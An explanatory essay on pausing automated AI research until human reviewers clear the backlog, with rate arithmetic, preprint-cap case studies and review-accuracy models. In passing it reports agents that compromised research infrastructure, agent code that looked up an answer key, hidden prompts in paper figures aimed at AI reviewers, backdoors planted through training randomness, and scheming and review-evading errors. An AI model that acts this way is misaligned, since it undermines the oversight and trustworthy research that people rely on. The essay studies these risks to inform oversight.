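# Pausing automated AI research so that human review can catch up

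## What a review backlog is and what a pause is supposed to do

A review backlog in AI research is finished work that no person has reviewed yet. At the companies that develop AI, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) now write code, run experiments, and draft reports and proofs faster than the people there can read the results. One proposed remedy is a pause, which means stopping the agents, or no longer relying on their work, until the reviewers have caught up.

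In automated research, agents choose or carry out most of the steps from idea to write-up, with little human work on each result. An output is one reviewable product of that research, such as a report, proof, experiment or code change. The production rate is the number of outputs agents make in a week, and the review rate is the number people can review in a week. When the production rate exceeds the review rate, the backlog of unreviewed outputs grows.

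### What agents do in research at the end of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of it. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

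OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates how often agents finish a task with no human help, and EconoTimes summarised the estimates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves models.

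OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the rise could come from better delegation. These numbers are also of limited use for judging review, because they measure success as doing what the researcher asked. An agent can run the requested experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, which is the kind of failure a reviewer has to find.

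In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Much of that runtime may have produced nothing useful, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. Still, a researcher who wanted to follow everything their agents did would have an average of nearly six workdays of activity to review each day.

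Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also sets out ways to track how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents. By Anthropic's index, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with care.

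In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged AI assistance the likely main cause. From that finding, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the researchers themselves had sped up roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. This estimate is much larger because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, so doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the labour. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Neither figure shows how much of the extra labour went into checking. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,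 so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

### Why unreviewed alignment research matters

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to tell whether they do. Its conclusions help a company decide whether the next model is safe to build or use. A mistake in this research can lead the company to trust a system it should not, whereas a mistake in an ordinary research project usually wastes time and money. The UK AI Security Institute has argued that undetected errors could add up to a convincing but false safety assessment (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*).

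Agents already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents tried to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour by changing how a model is trained, with 28 human researchers for comparison. Each researcher had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. The study covers only failures that a public benchmark or an automated audit can measure, so its results may not carry over to open-ended research, where there is no score to go by.

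### Checking, understanding and judging

People use "review" for three different activities. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves how often a model deceives its users on a standard test.

A reviewer can check that the result is correct by rerunning the test, reading the code and confirming that the rate fell by half. In mathematics, a reviewer can go through a proof line by line, or have a computer do so if the proof is written in a suitable formal language.

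A reviewer who has only checked that the reported number is correct cannot tell why the result holds. The method may have made the model more honest or taught it to recognise the test, and both explanations fit the same number.

The reviewer must also judge what the result implies, because even a genuine improvement on a test doesn't show how the model will behave in ordinary use. The study of the ten alignment failures includes two caveats about this. Its tests are only proxies for misbehaviour after deployment, and it did not examine whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave after deployment and whether the improvements will last, but can't learn either from the code or the score.

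Few outputs will get all three. Reviewers can triage a large pile by quickly sorting it into outputs to read closely, set aside or discard. Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its agents' behaviour. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to people, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These transcripts record what agents did rather than research findings, but the sorting problem is much the same.

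Deep review is the other extreme. A person reconstructs the reasoning, or reruns the work, well enough to explain the result and defend it against objections. This covers checking and understanding, and it puts the reviewer in a position to judge.

### Three kinds of pause

"Pause" is just as loose a word. A company could halt the making of new outputs, the use of unreviewed ones, or their publication.

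A pause on production means that agents make nothing new. OpenAI came close to one in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which its models train, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It did this for security, not to clear a backlog. The halt was also partial, which matters because researchers can move computing power to work that is still allowed. They did so in August, when the company put extra restrictions on one class of model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power given to Astra in the training runs that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop.

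Under a pause on use, agents keep working, but nobody builds on an output until a person has reviewed it. Anthropic has described a small example, retold by The Rundown AI, in which Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The repair may be good, but it isn't used until the engineer approves it. Applied to a whole research programme, the same rule would keep every unreviewed finding out of the next experiment or training run. Some of the waiting periods that AI companies proposed in 2026 work similarly, but apply to entire models.

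A pause on release only keeps outputs from the public. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A pause on release would have held the manuscripts back until mathematicians had read them, but OpenAI's own agents could still have built on the faulty argument in the meantime.

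Of the three, only a pause on production can stop the backlog from growing. A pause on use lets the backlog grow but prevents it from causing harm, as long as people comply.

### The hope that reviewers can keep up

The idea that people could supervise large amounts of machine-made research comes from Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2022. That year, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he defended the company's plan to hand much of that work to AI. Part of his defence was the general principle that evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it. If that holds for alignment research, he argued, people can leave most of the producing to machines and spend their own time on evaluation.

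Leike drew the evidence from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and buyers can compare telephones they could not build. The example closest to research was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they reached the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of them.

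That last figure is weaker support than it looks, because a selective conference rejects most papers and committees will often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on about 62% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are accurate, since both can accept the same paper and miss the same mistake. Leike conceded some of this, writing that reviewing research is "notoriously difficult" and that the examples do not prove the principle for alignment research. A second argument is harder to dismiss. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and the field would be in trouble with or without AI.

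Leike also named two situations in which the principle might fail. The first is when the work was designed to deceive. For instance, someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will see nothing wrong with the code. The second is when reviewers cannot safely test the work. If code might contain an attack, nobody should run it before the review, and writing the program from scratch could then take less effort than finding the flaw.

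Leike's plan bears on pauses in two ways. First, it required people to discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate, which amounts to a strict, standing pause on using that work. Second, its principle compares the effort of producing a single piece of work with the effort of judging it. Twelve hours of review is little compared with the thousand hours people spend writing a paper, but the review still takes twelve hours when an agent finishes a paper overnight.

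### The argument for a pause

People who want to stop automated research so that human review can catch up do not always spell out their reasoning. Put as a chain of premises, it runs like this:

1. Unreviewed output contains errors that matter.
2. A halt stops the pile from growing.
3. Reviewers who have enough time will find the errors.
4. People act on what the reviewers find before anyone uses the results.
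5. The gain survives the restart.

The sections that follow test these premises. The argument needs all of them, and each carries more than its wording suggests.

The first is about consequences as well as frequency. The sign error in OpenAI's mathematics did damage because other work relied on the argument it broke, whereas a misprint in a report that nobody uses does none. A key result is an output that many later outputs or decisions depend on, and the danger of a backlog depends largely on how many faulty key results it contains.

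The second premise is obviously true of a complete pause on production. But a real pause covers only certain models, teams or companies, and the August figures from OpenAI are a reminder that work can move to those it doesn't cover.

Leike's principle matters most in the third premise, which concerns the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer finds a serious flaw in an output that has one. For example, a recent cryptography preprint claimed a breakthrough in constructing very short proofs that a computation is correct. Its definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which was a fatal flaw. The first human reviewers missed it. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google model found it when prompted to write a review, criticise its own findings and then revise.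 The case does not show whether the first reviewers would have caught the flaw with another week.

The fourth premise is that a reviewer's warning reaches someone with the authority to stop a training run or a launch, that it arrives in time, and that the person heeds it. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts within a day, but by then they were public. Inside a company there can be even less time to act, because a code change may enter the next experiment within the hour.

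When the pause ends, agents will resume work at their old pace or faster. The value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use, at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September, though more expensive models account for some of the increase. The fifth premise therefore requires a pause to produce a benefit that lasts once the next month's output arrives, such as a corrected key result, a larger staff of reviewers, or people who now understand a method they previously took on trust.

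## When a pause can clear the backlog: the arithmetic of production and review

Two premises of the argument for a pause are that a halt stops the backlog from growing and that the gain lasts after research resumes. Simple arithmetic can do much to test both. For simplicity, we assume for now that reviewers find every error in what they read. Even then, the effect of a pause depends mostly on the ratio of the production rate to the review rate.

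### The backlog model

Let λ be the rate at which agents produce outputs and μ the rate at which people review them, both in outputs per week. While agents run, the backlog grows by λ − μ a week. During a full pause on production, it shrinks by μ a week, so a backlog of B outputs takes B/μ weeks to clear.

Suppose a laboratory's agents make 100 outputs a week and its staff can review 10. After ten weeks the agents have made 1,000 outputs, the staff have reviewed 100, and 900 are waiting. Clearing them takes a pause of 90 weeks. A four-week pause clears 40 and leaves 860. Once the agents restart, the backlog grows by 90 a week again and is back to 900 in about three days.

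The backlog is smaller and the pause shorter when the production and review rates are close. If the same staff could review 80 outputs a week, ten weeks of running would leave 200 waiting, and a pause of two and a half weeks would clear them.

The model also gives the largest share of the time that agents can run. Let them run for R weeks, stop for P weeks, and repeat. The backlog gains (λ − μ)R while they run and loses μP while they are stopped, so it stays level or shrinks from one cycle to the next only if (λ − μ)R ≤ μP. Adding μR to both sides gives λR ≤ μ(R + P), which rearranges to

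R/(R + P) ≤ μ/λ.

The left side is the share of time that agents run. In the example it can be at most 10%, which means at least nine weeks of pause for every week of work. If agents run for a larger share of the time, the backlog grows without limit, however many pauses the laboratory takes.

### A pause compared with a cap

Agents that make 100 outputs a week but run only a tenth of the time average 10 a week. In general, agents that make λ outputs a week but run only μ/λ of the time average μ a week, which is the review rate. A laboratory that never paused its agents but capped them at μ outputs a week would therefore end up with the same amount of reviewed research.

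The timing differs, and the cap is mostly better. If agents run for one week and stop for nine, they make 100 outputs in the first week, and reviewers take all ten weeks to get through them. The average output waits four and a half weeks for its review, and the last one waits nine. Under a cap of 10 a week, people can review each output soon after an agent finishes it, while whoever asked for it still remembers why. The cap also reduces the risk of agents building on unreviewed work, because there is less of it at any time.

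A pause is easier to enforce than a cap on output, because anyone with access to the machines can tell whether agents are running. A cap requires someone to count outputs, and agents can stay under it by putting three experiments into one report.

A pause on use leads to the same limit. Agents still make 100 outputs a week, but the laboratory may build on only the 10 that people have reviewed. Reviewers can pick the 10 most promising outputs after seeing what the agents produced, whereas a laboratory with a cap has to choose its projects beforehand. But the laboratory that pauses use also pays for the computing behind 90 outputs a week that it can't use.

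### What changes the result

The example holds both rates constant, but in practice both would change. Production rises as models improve. Suppose it doubles every six months, and the pause stops the agents' research but not the development of better models elsewhere. By the end of the 90-week pause, new agents could produce about 1,100 outputs a week. The staff would restart with no backlog, but they could run the agents under 1% of the time, down from 10% before the pause.

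The review rate can fall during a long pause. Reviewers tire, and they lose context as the people who commissioned an experiment move on or forget its purpose. If the rate dropped by 1% each week, clearing the 900 outputs would take about 229 weeks instead of 90. If it dropped by 2% each week, reviewers would never finish, because the total reviewed would level off at 500. Reviewers may also get faster as they learn the agents' methods, in which case the work would take less than 90 weeks.

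Some outputs make sense only to a person who has already read earlier ones. Ten reviewers who each take a week per output can review 900 independent outputs in 90 weeks. But if 120 of the outputs form a chain in which each builds on the last, the chain alone takes 120 weeks, and hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten that time. If reviewers find a fatal error near the start of the chain, though, they can skip everything that depends on it.

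Triage helps more than any of these if most outputs don't need deep review. If a share s of outputs needs it, reviewers can keep up as long as sλ ≤ μ. In the example, s must be 10% or less, and the quick look must correctly identify the outputs that need deep review.

That condition leaves out the time spent on the quick look at each output. If a deep review takes 20 hours, a staff that can do 10 a week has 200 hours a week. Spending one hour on each of 100 new outputs uses half of that time and leaves enough for five deep reviews. In general, if the quick look takes t hours per output and a deep review takes h, reviewers keep up only when s ≤ μ/λ − t/h. In the example, the limit on s is 10% − 5% = 5%. If the quick look takes two hours per output, or if it takes one hour but the agents produce 200 outputs a week, it uses all 200 hours and leaves no time for deep review.

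### How many reviewers a society of agents would need

*A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, provides a measured production rate. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies with code and data, an average of 78 a week. The rate was probably higher towards the end, because the experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit the papers.

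Other systems work at a similar or larger scale. FARS, which *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) uses as a test case for human oversight, wrote 166 papers in about 417 hours of continuous running, or roughly 67 a week. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, a deployment of some ten thousand research agents. If each wrote at the pace of the agents in the alphaXiv experiment, together they would produce more than 800 papers a week.

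The number of people needed to review 78 studies a week depends on the hours each study takes, and any figure for those hours is an assumption. The lowest figure in the table below is three hours, for one quick conference review. The next is 12 hours, Leike's count for the four reviews of a NeurIPS paper. A deep review might take one or two working weeks. The last column shows how long a pause would have been needed at the end of the twelve weeks if each of the 35 laboratories had lent one full-time reviewer from the start.

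| Hours per study | Review hours per week | Full-time reviewers to keep up | Pause needed with 35 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 234 | 6 | none |
| 12 | 936 | 24 | none |
| 40 | 3,120 | 78 | 15 weeks |
| 80 | 6,240 | 156 | 41 weeks |

Few researchers review full time. If each could spare four hours a week, keeping up would take ten times as many people, or 234 at 12 hours per study and 780 at 40 hours. However, the agents' studies would have been fairly easy to divide among reviewers. According to Maier, chains of citations between the studies were no longer than chance would produce, so one reviewer would seldom have had to wait for another.

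Many of the studies may not have warranted a 40-hour review. The largest group concerned continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Only 20% of the 125 core studies in that group introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 papers on the subject accepted at major conferences. If only a fifth of all the agents' studies needed a 40-hour review, and a half-hour look at each study was enough to identify that fifth, 17 full-time reviewers could keep up instead of 78.

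But originality is a poor guide to which studies could mislead someone. Many of the agents' studies reported null results, meaning they found no statistically significant effect. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% wrongly treated the result as proof of no effect, when a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one. An AI company that made the same mistake about a dangerous tendency in a model would conclude that the model was safe, and a reviewer sorting by originality would have set the study aside.

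### Limits that preprint servers have tried

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, usually after a brief check by volunteer moderators. Several have limited what they accept because the moderators could not keep up.

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, stopped accepting new papers on AI topics for 90 days. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and papers that theorized about the future of AI. SocArXiv exempted papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted and, case by case, empirical social science on subjects such as how AI affects workers. It had recently begun requiring submitters to link an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, and had narrowed the subjects it accepted.

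SocArXiv gave two reasons for the halt. A blanket rule would let moderators reject such papers faster and encourage their authors to distribute them some other way, and a volunteer committee would use the time to write a policy on AI-generated work. In terms of the model, the rule mainly reduced the minutes moderators spent on each unwanted paper. It did not stop anyone from writing papers. It sorted papers by subject because the server had no technical means of recognising AI-written text, so an AI-generated paper about housing would still have reached the moderators. Any benefit beyond the 90 days had to come from the new policy.

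*Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports a more drastic halt. In August 2025, the Center for Open Science indefinitely suspended submissions to its general server, OSF Preprints. This keeps a backlog from growing, but researchers lose the service while the suspension lasts.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, chose a cap. Since October 1, 2026, each person has been able to submit at most two papers per calendar month. As Boboris explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. With about 300 volunteer moderators, by Cutts's count, that comes to some 135 submissions per moderator in a month. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out good practice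 for authors who use AI.

In October, the first month of the cap, submissions rose another 4% to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is little evidence, and the total might have been higher without the cap, but a limit on each person need not limit the total.

Total submissions equal the number of submitters multiplied by the average number of papers each submits. arXiv capped only the number of papers per submitter, so about 20,000 people submitting two each would match September's record. The cap covers every subject category and counts rejected submissions, but it doesn't count papers that someone else submits, according to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026). Co-authors can therefore take turns submitting, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do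 this.

Above all, very few people in mathematics were submitting enough for the cap to affect them. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted the submissions that named each mathematics author between January and August 2026. Only 3.80% of authors appeared on five or more, and 0.49% on ten or more. The cap would have allowed each of them 16 over those eight months, not counting papers that a co-author submitted. It could still affect someone who finished three papers in the same month, and prolific authors may be more common in other fields.

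The figures from Nee and colleagues also imply that the number of active mathematics authors grew by about 17% in a year. The number with at least ten submissions rose by 170%, but this group was so small that much of the growth would have occurred even if they had been held back.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objected to the cap for a different reason. In Avasthi's view, arXiv has limited how fast science enters the record to what its volunteers have time to review, when people working with AI can now go from a question to a result in days. That description is accurate, and in the backlog model the same limit applies under any rule that requires people to review all work before it counts. Whether that is a fault depends on what happens to unreviewed work. A delay at arXiv holds up papers that readers can judge for themselves, while a delay at an AI company can stop agents from building on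 mistakes.

### Limiting the flow into review

A cap on the total would avoid the weakness of arXiv's rule. Naito (2026) argues for one in *Flow-by-Flow*, starting from a condition much like μ ≥ λ but measured in hours. If V is the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available, substantive review is possible only while V × L ≤ C.

When the load exceeds capacity, a backlog may grow, or reviewers may keep the queue short by spending less time on each item. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A laboratory that judged its review by the size of its backlog would not notice such a drop in the detection rate.

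The central result is that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds review capacity if hiring and training add only a fixed amount each year, however much spare capacity there was at the start. Extra capacity only delays the overload. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time that remains, and stopping growth altogether removes the problem. On arXiv, where submissions doubled in two years, doubling the number of moderators would delay the overload by two years if that pace continued.

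A single pause does less than any of these measures. It clears part of the backlog but doesn't change the load, its growth or the number of reviewers. Naito's result is therefore evidence against the premise that the gain lasts after research restarts, unless people use the pause to change one of the three.

Naito proposes that institutions cap the total load they admit for review. They would estimate the load from features anyone can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references, so that deciding what to admit doesn't take up scarce review time. Estimating load this way also deals with submitters who put more into each document to get around a limit on the number of documents. Submitters could exceed the cap by accepting a waiting period tied to their identity.

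Naito answers several objections, including the claim that more accurate AI will make review easier. Greater accuracy lowers the share of outputs with errors, but the number of errors still rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For instance, ten outputs a week with a 10% error rate contain one error, while 100 with a 2% error rate contain two.

The proposal is theoretical, and its numbers rest on assumed ranges. Across those ranges, it delayed the point at which load exceeds capacity by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. In most of the simulated cases, the advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the limit within about six years. Naito also lists limits per submitter among the measures that slow growth, but they do so only while the number of submitters stays about the same, and the arXiv figures suggest that it doesn't.

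Naito restricts the argument to fields where anyone may submit, a person is accountable for errors, mistakes can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish correctness. The first condition doesn't hold for research inside an AI company, because the company decides how many agents to run. It could cap the total immediately, without waiting periods or identity checks. The obstacle is the cost of leaving agents idle, especially if competitors keep theirs running.

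### The review death spiral

The arithmetic so far assumes that production does not depend on the quality of review. In academic publishing it does, and overload can lead to more overload. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, extend a model by Bergstrom and Gross to describe how. When submissions exceed what reviewers can handle, reviewers make more mistakes, so acceptance becomes more random. Authors with weak papers then have a better chance and submit more of them, which overloads the reviewers further.

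In the model, an author submits when the value of a publication multiplied by the chance of acceptance is at least the cost of submitting. Random error in the reviews stays at a base level until submissions exceed review capacity, then rises in proportion to the excess. AI writing tools lower the cost of submitting, which at first brings in only a few more papers. Below a critical cost, however, submissions jump and almost everyone submits. In one version of the model, this happens once about 70% of authors use AI writing tools, though the threshold depends on the assumptions.

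In Liu and Tan's starting point, which is meant to represent the time before AI, 53% of potential authors submit and accepted papers have an average quality of 0.447. In their projection of current trends, 99.9% submit and the average quality of accepted papers falls to 0.346. The average for all potential papers is about 0.286, so review would still raise quality above that average, but by nearly two thirds less than before.

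Even doubling the number of reviewers leaves the model in its collapsed state, because reviews at the base level of error are too unreliable to discourage weak submissions. Recovery requires reviews that distinguish strong papers from weak ones with roughly half that error. Liu and Tan also compare equal changes to different parts of the model and find that easier submission does almost twice as much harm as better reviewing does good. That ratio depends heavily on the units. They change each quantity by 0.15, but the base error is 0.06 and can't fall below zero.

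Because of this feedback, a pause could have a lasting effect in one situation. For some costs of submitting, the model has both a healthy state and a collapsed one, and the system stays in whichever it is already in. A pause long enough to clear the queue could let reviewers work carefully again and convince people with weak papers that submitting is pointless, returning the system to the healthy state. But if AI has pushed the cost of submitting below the critical level, the healthy state no longer exists, and the overload returns after the restart.

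Liu and Tan propose AI-assisted reviewing, with people keeping the final decision on acceptance. They argue that only AI can make reviews more precise on the scale required. Some evidence supports this. King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But they cite a comparison on 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

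The spiral depends on whether reviewers can tell sound work from unsound work, which the alphaXiv experiment tested directly. One of its laboratories founded a journal in which agents completed 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Agents that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Their objections therefore gave an editor almost no help in telling broken papers from corrected ones.

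Agents did much better when they examined or ran the code. At one point the journal's referees stopped work because the laboratory had run out of credit, so the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One program, for example, looked up the answer key. Another agent wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

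Checks of this kind could greatly raise the review rate wherever an agent can test a claim by running something. But many of the agents ran on the same families of models and had the same blind spots. Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a case in which a researcher found that figures in published papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. Running the code also does not settle what a result means, and interpretation was the agents' weakest point. Their own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions.

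## Lack of time and lack of comprehension

The backlog model assumes that reviewers find every flaw in what they read. The argument for a pause assumes only that they would find the serious flaws if they had enough time. Whether they would depends on why they miss flaws now. A reviewer who has ten minutes for a long report would find more in an afternoon, but one who can't follow the method would still miss flaws in an afternoon, and perhaps even in a year.

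### Two limits on one curve

Let p(t) be the chance that a reviewer has found a given serious flaw after t hours of reading, and suppose it follows the curve

p(t) = p_max(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

Here p_max is the chance that this reviewer could ever find the flaw by reading in this way, and τ is the average number of hours the reviewer takes to find it, if they can. The detection rate is p(t) at the number of hours the reviewer spends.

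The chance of missing the flaw then has two parts:

1 − p(t) = (1 − p_max) + p_max e^(−t/τ).

Part of the shortfall in human review comes from lack of time, and part comes from lack of comprehension. More hours shrink only the first part. Review is time-limited when the first part is larger and comprehension-limited when the second is.

The table compares two reviewers. The numbers are invented to show the shape of the curve.

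| Hours of reading | p_max = 0.95, τ = 40 hours | p_max = 0.15, τ = 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 21% | 13% |
| 20 | 37% | 15% |
| 80 | 82% | 15% |

Increasing the review time from 10 hours to 80 raises one reviewer's result from 21% to 82% and the other's from 13% to 15%. But after three hours they do equally well, so a single short review can't show whether a reviewer lacks time or comprehension.

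The 90-week pause in the backlog example allowed 20 hours per output. At that pace, reviewers like those in the middle column would miss 63% of the flaws, and reviewers like those in the right column would miss 85%. Spending 80 hours on each output would lengthen the pause to 360 weeks. Time-limited reviewers would then catch more flaws, but only after a very long delay, while comprehension-limited reviewers would catch almost no additional flaws.

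Both p_max and τ depend on the reviewer, the work and the way of reading. The same person can be time-limited when checking an experiment's code and comprehension-limited when judging what its result implies. Real reviewers won't follow the curve exactly. Someone learning a new theory may find nothing for months and then, once they understand it, see several problems in a week.

### Which obstacles more time removes

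Extra time helps most reliably when the obstacle to review is length. A long proof made of ordinary steps has a large τ, but a competent reader can still finish it.

Missing background takes longer to fix, and rereading the output does little to help. A reviewer who doesn't know the statistics behind an experiment needs a textbook or a colleague. Unfamiliar concepts are harder still, because there may be no textbook. If an agent invented the concept last week, the reviewer has to learn it from the agent's account, which may contain the mistake the review is meant to catch.

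Some questions have no agreed criteria for a right answer. Two experts can study a model's test results for a month and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Another month with the same results probably won't settle the matter, though a new experiment might.

Careful rereading is least effective against errors that look right. If training has shaped an agent's work to satisfy readers, a flawed but plausible argument may become more convincing on the second reading. A different method can still expose the error, as examining and running the code did in the alphaXiv experiment.

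### The argument that errors will survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research falls into these harder categories. They ask what could go wrong even if agents don't sabotage the work.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which one generation of agents helps people work out how to align the next generation and assess whether it is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Each round ends with an overall estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues think this process could produce a low estimate of risk that is compelling but badly wrong.

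**Some of the tasks are hard to supervise.** A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, though people may still judge it well, as when they decide whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of them is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test reveals about how an AI would behave in a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers can't safely create that situation and watch, so they have to reason from substitutes.

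Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists believed light travelled, as evidence that whole fields can misjudge such questions. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 overturned the idea. The example supports the claim about human judgement, but it also shows that the value of a pause depends on how researchers use it. Physicists changed their minds because of a new measurement and a new theory, and rereading the existing papers would have achieved little.

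Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much of alignment research is like this. They expect that in the early stages of automation, agents will mostly do work that looks crisp while people make the most important judgements. OpenAI described its own research in similar terms in September 2026. Extra review time should therefore still help with much of today's work. But the crisp tasks also involve small judgements, such as which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and how to build the test environment, and a reviewer who confirms that the code runs may miss them.

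**Errors by AI may be harder to spot than human ones.** One reason is optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes people notice become rarer and those they overlook remain. Suppose agents make 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time, so that reviewers catch 50 of the 100. If training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Reviewers catch 9 of those 50, so the detection rate drops from 50% to 18%.

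But in this invented example, the number of errors that get past the reviewers has also dropped, from 50 to 41. Selection makes review less productive without making the research worse. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. For that to happen, agents must also learn to make their errors more convincing, or make new errors that people would not. Both are possible, but neither follows from the selection effect alone.

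Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that contains the word "scheming", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to look for that. But once someone has noticed it, a short script can search every experiment for the same mistake, so a few weeks of investigation could do a lot to find and fix unfamiliar errors like this.

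Finally, aligning superhuman AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all, in which case p_max is close to zero for everyone. This is the most speculative part of the case, since Bowkis and colleagues give no example of such an argument from existing alignment research.

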